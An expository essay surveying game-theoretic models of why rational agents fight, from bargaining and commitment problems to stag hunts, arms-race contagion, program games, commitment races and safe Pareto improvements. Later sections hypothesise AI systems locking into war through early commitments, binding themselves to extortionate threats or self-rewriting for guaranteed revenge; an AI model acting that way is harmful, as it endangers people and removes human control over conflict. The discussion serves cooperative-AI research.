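The shift can also take place inside a country. Suppose a government controls 90 per cent of the country's resources while it is in office and would get 10 per cent if it lost power. It has a 40 per cent chance of keeping office if it makes peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. Each side is equally likely to win. War destroys 10 per cent of what the two countries are fighting over, and the loser gets nothing. The government can expect 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 per cent of whatever its country holds after a settlement, and 82 per cent after a victory. Going to war therefore gives it an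 expected 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.82 = 37 per cent of the disputed total. To match that, a settlement would have to give its country 88 per cent of the total. The opponent would be left with 12 per cent, but it can expect 45 per cent by fighting, so it will not agree.

The government's rivals at home would gain from peace and could afford to pay for it. But they would have to promise the government a generous share after it lost office, and once in power they would have no reason to keep that promise. Powell's model suggests one reason why citizens might be unable to buy off a leader who profits from war.

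### How fighting could end the problem

Commitment problems may explain long wars better than private information does. According to figures Powell cites, the 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After several years of fighting, both sides ought to know a good deal about each other's strength, but they may still have reason to distrust a settlement. For instance, rebels who lay down their arms while the government is weak have to expect it to recover.

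Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account does not explain how such a war ends. Fighting can reveal private information, but it is less clear how fighting makes a promise believable unless one side destroys the other. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended before either side won a total military victory. If the commitment problem was still there when the two sides made peace, it cannot have been what kept them fighting.

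Leventoğlu and Slantchev model a war as a series of battles. Before each battle the two sides can agree on a division, but either can then break the agreement with a surprise attack. The attacker gains an advantage because the unprepared side bears all the risk of collapse, but this advantage lasts only for that battle. They think this is more realistic than an advantage that lasts for the whole war. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor but lost the war, whereas the Spartans ended the Peloponnesian War by surprising the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami.

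A side that fears a surprise attack might try to deter it by threatening a long and costly war. The threat would not be credible, because both sides would want to settle as soon as possible once the battle was over. This wish for peace makes surprise attacks more tempting. Fighting eventually makes peace possible by destroying resources, which leaves less to gain from carrying on. By then the two sides may have lost more than the original prize was worth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for a war of this kind but not sufficient, since two sides that could credibly threaten to punish a surprise would stay at peace.

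Their objection carries less weight against preventive war, because a declining state doesn't have to destroy its rival to stop the shift in power. In the yearly territory example, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 80 per cent. A short war that destroyed the factories behind A's growth and limited the rise to 34 per cent would remove B's reason to go on fighting, and the two sides could then settle.

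### When peace costs more than war

In all these models, states get their weapons for free. Powell points out that if a state has to pay for them, deterring an attack forever may cost more than removing the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had built a large nuclear force. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter an attack, but he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the country might owe it to future generations to start a war at the best moment.

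Suppose A and B each earn 10 a year and must each spend 3 a year on arms to deter the other. With d at 0.9, armed peace is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 to each. A war would cost each 20, and they would be equally likely to win. The winner would take both incomes and have nobody left to arm against, so war is worth 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80 to each, and both prefer it to armed peace. Unarmed peace would be worth 100 to each, but if both disarmed, either could rearm and seize everything.

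Patience helps players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes war more attractive, because a patient state gives more weight to future military spending. Two sides with a d of 0.8 would put the cost of that spending at 15 each, less than the 20 that a war would cost, so they would stay at peace.

The argument depends heavily on what the winner gains. If the winner still had to spend more than 2 a year on arms, to guard against other states or hold down the conquered population, armed peace would be the better choice even at a d of 0.9. Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarise earlier models with similar results. In those models, arming for leverage in negotiations can prevent war in the short run, but peace becomes harder to maintain if the winner of a war gains a lasting advantage, and hardest if it eliminates its rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev mention a model of Slantchev's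 in which private information leads states to make arming decisions that cause a war of this kind.

*Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) takes the cost of arming from national military budgets. It estimates the cost of war from detailed studies of particular conflicts, using the number of battle deaths to project the total costs of others. It concludes that arming has been more expensive than war. Part of the reason is that most states pay for armed forces most of the time, while wars are much less common. The comparison doesn't show that those states would have saved money by fighting, because some of the spending may have kept wars rare.

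## Mutual fear among agents who prefer peace

Fearon's gunslingers would each shoot the other in the back even if they felt perfectly safe. Two agents who would both prefer peace can also end up fighting if neither is sure enough that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

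### The stag hunt

Suppose A and B each choose whether to wait or attack. A's utility again comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | −6, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, −6 | 1, 1 |

Both sides like mutual restraint best. If A is sure that B will wait, A does better to wait too, getting 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will attack, A does better to attack, getting 1 instead of −6. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both attack. In the second, each side gets 1 when it could have had 4.

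Let q be the probability A assigns to B attacking. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q to A, and attacking is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q. Attacking is better when 8q > 1, which means q is above 12.5 per cent. The threshold is low because A loses only 1 by attacking a rival who would have waited, but loses 7 by waiting for a rival who attacks.

A's "fear" in this game is just the number q. Whether A is a computer program or a terrified person, it would do best to attack if it put q at 13 per cent and to wait if it put q at 12 per cent. It is not obvious why either side should put q as high as 13 per cent. If each knows that the other is rational and has these payoffs, each knows that the other would prefer peace.

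### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether a small initial fear could grow through calculation alone. In a later version of the paper, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to fire first.

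Schelling begins with a model in which each side has some chance of attacking when it should not, because of irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both chances. Worrying about the other side's worries does not add to the fear in this model, because both can see whether the original chances are high enough to justify an attack. If each side in the stag hunt above has a 12 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose to wait, and each can expect a payoff of about 2.8. If B's chance rises to 13 per cent, A attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, so each gets 1.

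A side may therefore gain by giving up its ability to surprise the other. If attacking a waiting B brought A only 1 instead of 3, A would attack only if q exceeded 30 per cent, and B would have less reason to fear A. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

If the householder and the burglar shoot from nerves, their fears feed on each other. The householder's fright makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the burglar, and the burglar's fright makes the householder more nervous. Schelling calls this kind of theory physiological rather than intellectual, since neither man is choosing his best strategy.

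He then describes how unemotional agents could behave similarly. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A country that thinks an attack more likely will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack after a false alarm. Its rival now faces more danger and adjusts its own system in the same way.

Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons other than a false alarm, and accepts 0.5 percentage points of false-alarm risk for every point of danger it sees in the other. Each side's total chance of attacking settles at 4 per cent, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each accepted 0.9 points instead, the total would settle at 20 per cent, which is high enough in the stag hunt for both to attack on purpose. Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can observe how much evidence the other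 will require before it fires.

### The security dilemma

False alarms are a problem of misperception, which *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) defines as imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. The paper distinguishes this from mistrust, which is uncertainty about the adversary's goals or capabilities. Mistrust can start a spiral even when both sides observe each other's actions perfectly.

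The political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis described a spiral of mutual fear that they called the security dilemma. Where no authority protects states from each other, a state that tries to make itself safer may make its neighbour less safe. Most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, so the neighbour cannot tell why the state is arming. The neighbour arms in response, which gives the first state more reason to worry.

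Jervis used a stag hunt to analyse the dilemma in 1978, but he thought the spiral happened partly because leaders did not understand it. Fearon doubts that the dilemma, as scholars usually state it, explains war between rational states at all. If a state arms and its frightened neighbour attacks, the state should have looked for a bargain if it foresaw the attack. If it did not foresee the attack, scholars have to explain why the neighbour could not have warned it.

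### How a small fear spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) explains arms races without assuming that leaders are confused. In its model, two players each decide whether to build new weapons without knowing how much the other dislikes doing so.

Suppose a player who stays unarmed while the other arms loses 10. Arming costs each player anything from 0 to 5, with every value equally likely, and each player knows its own cost but not the other's. A player who arms alone gains 0.05. If neither arms, both get 0.

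Only one player in a hundred has a cost below 0.05 and so will arm whatever the rival does. All the others would stay unarmed if they were sure that their rival would too. But if the rival arms with probability p, a player who stays unarmed loses 10p on average, so arming is better for anyone whose cost is below 10p + 0.05(1 − p). The table applies this rule repeatedly, with each row starting from the share of players shown to arm in the row above.

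| Chance that the rival arms | Arming pays if it costs less than | Share of players who arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3% |
| 3% | 0.35 | 7% |
| 7% | 0.74 | 15% |
| 15% | 1.53 | 31% |
| 31% | 3.09 | 62% |
| 62% | 6.19 | 100% |

Everyone arms, although each player knows there is a 99 per cent chance that its rival would prefer to match its restraint. Each loses 2.5 on average, and even the aggressive players would have done better if nobody had armed. In their 2024 survey, Baliga and Sjöström apply the same reasoning to a decision to attack and call the result the Hobbesian trap. They quote Hobbes's remark that people must suspect everyone "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", because nobody can tell the two apart.

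Players can be aggressive just because they find weapons cheap enough, even if they are neither angry nor irrational. Agents can therefore fall into the trap even when they all know that the others are calm and rational.

Better reasoning does not help here. A player with a cost of 3 has no reason to arm until the fifth row of the table. Two such players who stopped reasoning after the third row would both stay unarmed and get 0, while two who reasoned to the end would each lose 3. In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, the same kind of step-by-step reasoning led Alice and Bob to call off their bet. In *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) conclude that thinking about what others think makes the trap worse for civilisations that struggle to communicate and could destroy each other pre-emptively.

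Arming spreads only if there are players at every level of reluctance. Suppose that 1 per cent of players are still aggressive, but arming costs all the others between 2 and 5. A 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival justifies arming only at a cost below 0.15, so the reasoning stops at the first row, and the other 99 per cent can safely stay unarmed. They would still arm if they expected everyone else to, but a few aggressive players are no longer enough to make them expect that.

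Baliga and Sjöström call the general requirement the multiplier condition. For every possible cost, the share of players with a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least equal to that cost. In the original example, a cost of 2 meets the condition because 40 per cent of players have a lower cost and 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the gap, a cost just under 2 fails it because 0.01 × 10 is only 0.1. The contagion also cannot start if everyone knows one of the two players' costs. Similarly, Schelling's first model produced no spiral because each side knew exactly how likely the other was to attack by mistake.

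### Whether talking would be enough

Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. In the game between A and B, A can promise to wait. If B believes the promise and waits, A does best to keep it.

But A would make the same promise if it planned to attack, because attacking is worth 3 if its rival waits and only 1 if its rival also attacks. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt. A promise gives a suspicious side no new reason to trust, although it helps two sides that already trust each other a little.

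Fearon's point also does not cover games in which some players are secretly aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work in these games, even though every player wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. It can work because players differ in how much they want to know what the rival will do. In the example with costs from 0 to 5, suppose both players send either a friendly or a tough message before deciding whether to arm. One equilibrium is as follows.

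| Cost of arming | Message | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Friendly | Always arms |
| 0.36 to 0.93 | Tough | Arms unless the other is also tough |
| Above 0.93 | Friendly | Arms only if the other is tough |

Players with the lowest costs of arming pretend to be friendly so that they can arm against an unarmed rival. Those with middling costs mainly want to avoid being unarmed when the rival arms, so they send a tough message, which often provokes the rival to arm but removes any doubt about what the rival will do. More than four players in five have costs above 0.93. After both sides send friendly messages, each of these players faces a rival who will stay unarmed 92 per cent of the time, and the 8 per cent chance that the rival arms is too small to justify the cost of arming.

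An arms race was certain without talk, but with it neither side arms in about 68 per cent of meetings. If only one player in 10,000 were aggressive, the figure would be about 96 per cent. Talk helps because the tough players identify themselves. This leaves a gap in the costs of arming among the players who sound friendly, and fear cannot spread across that gap.

Some friendly messages are still lies. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

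### Showing peaceful intentions

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that states can reveal their motives through what they do with their weapons. A state that wants only security can leave itself exposed in a way that a state bent on conquest would not. Baliga and Sjöström describe a version of his model in which each side first decides whether to mobilise, and a side that has not mobilised cannot attack.

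Suppose one agent in five in the stag hunt would attack whatever it expected the other to do. That is above the 12.5 per cent threshold, so without signals the peaceful agents attack too and get 1 each. If agents can signal by choosing whether to mobilise, a peaceful agent that stays unmobilised gets 4 against a peaceful rival and −6 against an aggressive one, an average of 2. In equilibrium, about 42 per cent of peaceful agents stay unmobilised, and two peaceful agents who meet avoid war about two times in three.

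The other peaceful agents mobilise as a precaution, which makes them look more dangerous. Aggressive agents make up 20 per cent of the population but 30 per cent of those who mobilise, so when both sides mobilise, both attack. Two peaceful agents can therefore go to war because each saw the other preparing to defend itself. Once more than 30 per cent of agents are aggressive, staying unmobilised is too dangerous, so all agents mobilise and fight.

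### Assumptions behind the disagreement

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that an advantage to striking first need not make a crisis dangerous, and describes games that remain completely stable despite it. In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell (2009) finds that the chance of a general nuclear exchange between two superpowers in such games is zero. He proves the same result for three superpowers if a first strike is worthwhile only when the probability of war seems greater than two-thirds.

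According to Fearon, Powell argued against Schelling that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of fear. But Powell's result is compatible with Baliga and Sjöström's. In the crises Powell studies, even a successful first strike brings terrible retaliation, so a state would strike only if every alternative seemed worse. Baliga and Sjöström's contagion, by contrast, starts with a player that would arm for gain. Without the aggressive 1 per cent in their example, nobody would have to arm unless everyone expected everyone else to.

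It can be hard to tell whether a real rival was aggressive, even long afterwards. Writers often cite the First World War as a case of mutual fear, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. Leaders in 1914 had to judge each other's motives in days, with far less evidence than historians have now.

The size of the first-strike advantage also matters. If attacking a waiting rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, where friendly messages are useless. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) shows that if the advantage is small or fighting is very damaging, the game may resemble Chicken, where fear makes a side back down and so keeps the peace. During the Cold War, people who blamed wars on mutual distrust wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while those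 who blamed them on weak deterrence wanted it to look tough. Either policy could cause a war if its supporters were wrong about which game the two countries were in.

Most of these models also assume only two sides. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers an agent that has found a rival but cannot rule out others nearby. In one example, the rival is certain to keep attacking, and striking it first raises the agent's expected survival from 1.91 to 2.63 periods out of three if nobody else intervenes. But an unseen agent might destroy the rival anyway or punish whoever strikes first. Striking is sure to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance of such an intervention at 44.5 per cent or less. Over two hundred further periods, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

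## Whether better commitment and disclosure would end conflict

Most of the fights described so far happen because one side cannot prove something about itself or commit to a future action. A strong country fights because it cannot prove its strength, or a declining one attacks because its rival cannot commit to sharing the territory later. Game theorists have proved a good part of the claim that agents would settle if they could open themselves to inspection and bind their future selves. But an agent that can bind itself to a fair deal can also bind itself to an unfair demand, and two such demands can clash.

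### Six causes of costly conflict

Clifton, with co-authors Martin and DiGiovanni, lists six ways in which agents who maximise expected utility can end up in a costly conflict.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A state bluffs about its strength |
| No means of committing to a deal | Both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma |
| An indivisible prize and no usable lottery | Two countries fight over a holy site |
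| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Both sides attack in a stag hunt |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers in Chicken each expect the other to swerve |
| Fear of a rival that punishes cooperation | An agent defects because defectors seem safer |

The informal argument that no source of conflict is missing works by elimination. Suppose first that the agents are in equilibrium. If a better equilibrium was available, they ended up in the wrong one. If none was available and they had no secrets, they must have been unable to commit or unable to use a lottery. Agents who have no secrets and can do both can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. If they did have secrets, someone could not or would not disclose them.

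Agents who are not in equilibrium have misjudged each other. Either they were aiming at different efficient outcomes, or at least one of them had given up on efficiency. Clifton thinks capable agents would give up on efficiency only if they feared a rival that punishes cooperation, and considers this implausible.

Better commitment and disclosure could remove the first three causes on the list, but they would not necessarily prevent miscoordination or a bad equilibrium. The list covers only agents who fit the definition of rationality, and it doesn't show how common each cause is.

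### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The claim about agents who can commit and use lotteries rests on a theorem in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010). One of the paper's examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs used earlier, each spouse gets 3 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who instead hires a tough lawyer, or none, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1. The spouses therefore cooperate even though they will never deal with each other again.

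Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its advertisement, rather than on the resulting price.

In any two-player game with a finite number of choices, suitable commitments can support every feasible outcome, including lotteries, that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. For example, two people disputing an indivisible banknote could sign a contract under which each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first person gets the note if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. Anyone who picks a number at random has an even chance whatever the other person writes, so they don't need a trusted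 outsider to toss a coin. The contract also stops the loser from fighting afterwards.

Computer programs can make such commitments by reading each other's code. In a 2004 model by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose B submits this program for the prisoner's dilemma: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

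| A's program | A's move | B's move | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each submit a program that can read the other's program and then choose a move. If B's program cooperates when A's is identical to it and defects otherwise, A does best to submit the same program. The same reasoning applies to B, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. An ordinary promise fails because A can break it once B has relied on it, but here A cannot change its move without changing the program that B's program reads.

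The rule is fragile because a single stray character makes two programs different. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a more tolerant program by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, about 20 steps long on average, until one step cooperates unconditionally and every earlier step copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets an average of only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

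Agents may be able to commit to cooperating without showing each other their code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each learning agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the whole plan. The plan binds them only if all accept. This mechanism also makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. But the simulated environment enforces the plan, and states have no comparable enforcer.

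### Disclosure on condition of a deal

A binding agreement is of limited use if A does not know what B would accept. Secrecy might collapse, however, if B could prove its strength. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning a war, and A offers B a share equal to its estimate of that chance. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would offer 50 per cent, so a B with a 75 per cent chance would do better to disclose it. A would then estimate a silent B's chance at 37.5 per cent, so a B with a 50 per cent chance would disclose too. A would then know that a silent B had a 25 per cent chance. Economists call this process unravelling.

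Unravelling can fail if proving one fact also reveals another. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, inspectors who assess country B's army would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the weak site, A would gain 0.2 and B would lose 0.3, while A would lose 0.25 by attacking the other site. A won't attack if it has to guess which site is weak, but it will after an inspection.

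In the earlier case, the prize is worth 1, B is equally likely to have an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A's best demand is 0.9, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses. If letting the inspectors in also exposes B to the surprise attack, a strong B that admits them can get at most 0.9 in a settlement and then loses 0.3 to the attack, which leaves it with at most 0.6. It gets 0.7 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

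B could instead commit to disclose everything only if A commits to a particular deal. Under one such deal, A leaves the weak site alone and takes 0.25 of the prize if B is strong and 0.85 if B is weak.

| | Payoff when A demands 0.9 | Payoff with conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weak B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A, on average | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A weak B can no longer collect a strong country's share just by claiming to be strong. Neither country gains by refusing the deal. If A refuses, B reveals nothing and fights, which leaves A with an average payoff of 0.4. If B refuses, A fights and B gets no more than its war payoff.

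DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could get if the others punished it. The result covers the buyer and seller for whom Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no ordinary procedure is fully efficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest how AI systems might do this in practice. Each system would place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but report only what both had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything more, the box would delete its contents.

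An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that a safe fallback makes disclosure easier. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, a language model interviewed each person in confidence and proposed new terms, which took effect only if both accepted, as they did 87 per cent of the time. A buyer with an urgent deadline has reason to hide it while negotiating the price but can safely reveal it afterwards. Yang and Nyarko also cite a procurement experiment in which 94 per cent of suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred site when asked after winning the auction, against 42 per cent of bidders asked beforehand. However, the model's proposals rarely changed the price, and these people already had a deal to fall back on, whereas the hardest disclosure in a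 crisis comes before any deal exists.

### When the abilities are missing or imperfect

Agents may be able to fight before they can make credible commitments. Clifton notes that early advanced AI systems might be capable of starting destructive conflicts but not of designing trustworthy successors or examining an opponent's inner workings. A system that could make itself more transparent might fall dangerously behind its rivals while it did so. Some facts may always take too many resources to verify. For example, if a civilisation's willingness to fight depended on enough details, a rival might have to run resource-intensive simulations to learn it.

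Sharing code is not enough either, because an agent must also show that the code controls its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a neural network's commitments may be encoded in its parameters, where another developer's system could not read them.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of committing to a move first disappears if the other side observes that move with even slight noise. In a game of Chicken, for example, driver A might throw out the steering wheel while driver B's view is slightly blurred. If B is already certain that A will swerve, B will attribute what looks like a flying steering wheel to the blur and drive straight on, so A gains nothing by throwing it out.

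*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but may secretly run others and reveal only the flattering results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from selective disclosure, the sender does worse than it could by committing fully. The model is about persuasion, but a state that invites observers to one successful missile test faces the same suspicion that it has hidden failures. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that a party able to prove what it knows may even do worse, in some equilibria, than if it had no proof to offer.

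Agents that can commit and disclose perfectly still have to choose the right equilibrium. If B's program always defects, no program can earn A more than 1, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect ordinary talk to solve this, and Clifton also thinks that agents who managed to coordinate would be unlikely to settle on an inefficient equilibrium. That seems reasonable when the parties care mainly about signing the same contract, but less so when each strongly prefers a different one.

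### Commitment races

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100. Before they talk, each can bind itself to accept nothing less than 70. If neither does, they split the prize evenly. If only one does, the other can take 30 or fight. If both do, their demands add up to 140, so they fight and get 10 each.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
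| **A commits to 70** | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

This is a game of Chicken. If B sees that A has committed, B does better to yield and get 30 than to fight and get 10, so each wants to commit first. But if it takes a day to verify what the other has done, both may commit on the same day and find out too late. If each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will commit, committing is worth 46 on average and staying flexible is worth 42, so both commit and they fight.

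Rational agents can clash even if they judge each other correctly. In one equilibrium, each commits half the time, so a quarter of meetings end in a fight and each side's average payoff is 40.

Disclosing strength would not help here, because neither side is hiding it. A needs to know B's choice, which B is making at the same time. Stronger commitments make the outcome worse, because two agents who could withdraw their demands would split the prize once they discovered the clash.

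Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are especially prone to races to commit first. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before it has thought carefully. For example, two AI systems might commit early to punishing bullies but use slightly different formulas for a fair split. When they met years later, each would see the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments would lock them into a war.

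One objection is that such clever agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards them for committing while they are still relatively ignorant. Another objection is that people seldom carry out terrible threats. Kokotajlo replies that a program, unlike a person, could rewrite itself to guarantee lifelong revenge. Kokotajlo presents the problem as a serious possibility but is not certain that it is a big one.

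Agents that can read each other's code may still clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with two assistants scheduling a meeting. The same thing can happen with the prize of 100. A cautious program might demand 70 but accept 30 from a rival whose code always demands 70. A stubborn program always demands 70, so it gets 70 against a cautious program and 10 against another stubborn one. If A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B's program is cautious rather than stubborn, A expects to get more by being stubborn than the 30 it could get by always giving way. If B reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs and fight.

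Credibility can also encourage threats. Suppose A demands 20 from B and threatens to destroy something B values at 40. A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. If B thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that A would do so, B expects to lose 16 by refusing, which is less than the 20 demanded. B therefore refuses, and A has no reason to make the threat. If A can fully bind itself to carrying out the threat, B will normally pay. But suppose one in five of the agents A might threaten has already bound itself never to pay, and A cannot tell which. A then expects to gain 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 from making the threat, and has to carry it out one time in five. Clifton warns that partial improvements in credibility could increase total losses in this way.

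One proposal is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If B accepted a demand for 70 slightly less than two thirds of the time, A would expect less than 50 from it and would do better to propose an even split. A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, expects smart agents to solve the problem in roughly this way. The reply from the agenda's side is that A may have committed to 70 earlier, when it expected B to follow a different policy. B would still accept most of the time in that case, so the proposal would limit the damage but would not prevent every fight.

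### Precedents and fair demands

Greedy commitments may become less attractive when the same two sides bargain repeatedly. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new prize in every period. Each can stay flexible or give up a small amount of payoff to commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments clash, neither gets that period's prize. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo.

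When players' choices cannot affect the status quo, they never commit to anything less than the whole prize. No player will give up any payoff to commit to a share it would get by staying flexible. Each player therefore expects a committed rival to demand more than the rival's status quo share, and demanding less than everything does worse than a suitable mix of demanding everything and staying flexible. Demanding everything is wasteful if the second half of the prize is worth less to a player than the first. For example, if a player values a share at its square root, an even split is worth about 0.71 to each, or 1.41 in total. Pei shows that the players' combined payoff in these equilibria is at most 1.

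The result changes if each division becomes the status quo for the next period. A player who gives in once then faces worse terms later, so committing to a fair share becomes worth the cost. Pei proves that when players are very patient and commitment costs are very small, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. They must still occasionally do something else, because if one player were sure to demand half, the other could avoid the commitment cost by staying flexible, and the first would then be tempted to demand everything.

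This gives able agents a reason to be moderate even if they are not kind. But Pei's model also has wasteful equilibria, so the players still have to find the good one. Players who clash in the model also lose only one period's prize, whereas a war might leave one side unable to bargain again.

### Making a clash less costly

Agents who cannot rule out a conflict may still be able to make it less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country lets an expert representative decide whether to send an army to claim the desert. If both representatives send armies, the countries fight a devastating war.

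The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only a political leader to make the claim, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands and back down in the same situations. If neither backs down, the result is a clash between leaders, in which nobody dies, instead of a war.

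A safe Pareto improvement is a change of this kind, which leaves every party at least as well off however the representatives would have played. In the example with a prize of 100, the two sides could agree that any clash will end in an even split, while their representatives still bargain as if it would bring them 10 each. If each commits half the time, they still clash in a quarter of meetings, but their average payoff rises from 40 to 50. The representatives must keep treating a clash as harmful, because otherwise neither would have reason to back down, and a side that expected its rival to back down would reject the arrangement.

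Oesterheld and Conitzer do not have to predict what the representatives will demand. They assume that representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and play two games with the same structure in the same way. The countries must also be able to see and enforce each other's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, extend this approach to choosing between games in general. However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check only afterwards, and find that in some settings it is computationally hard even to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

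A related idea is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it protects as if it mattered. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. For example, an AI system might respond to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against its owner. If simulating clouds took fewer resources than harming the owner, an extortionist would rather threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

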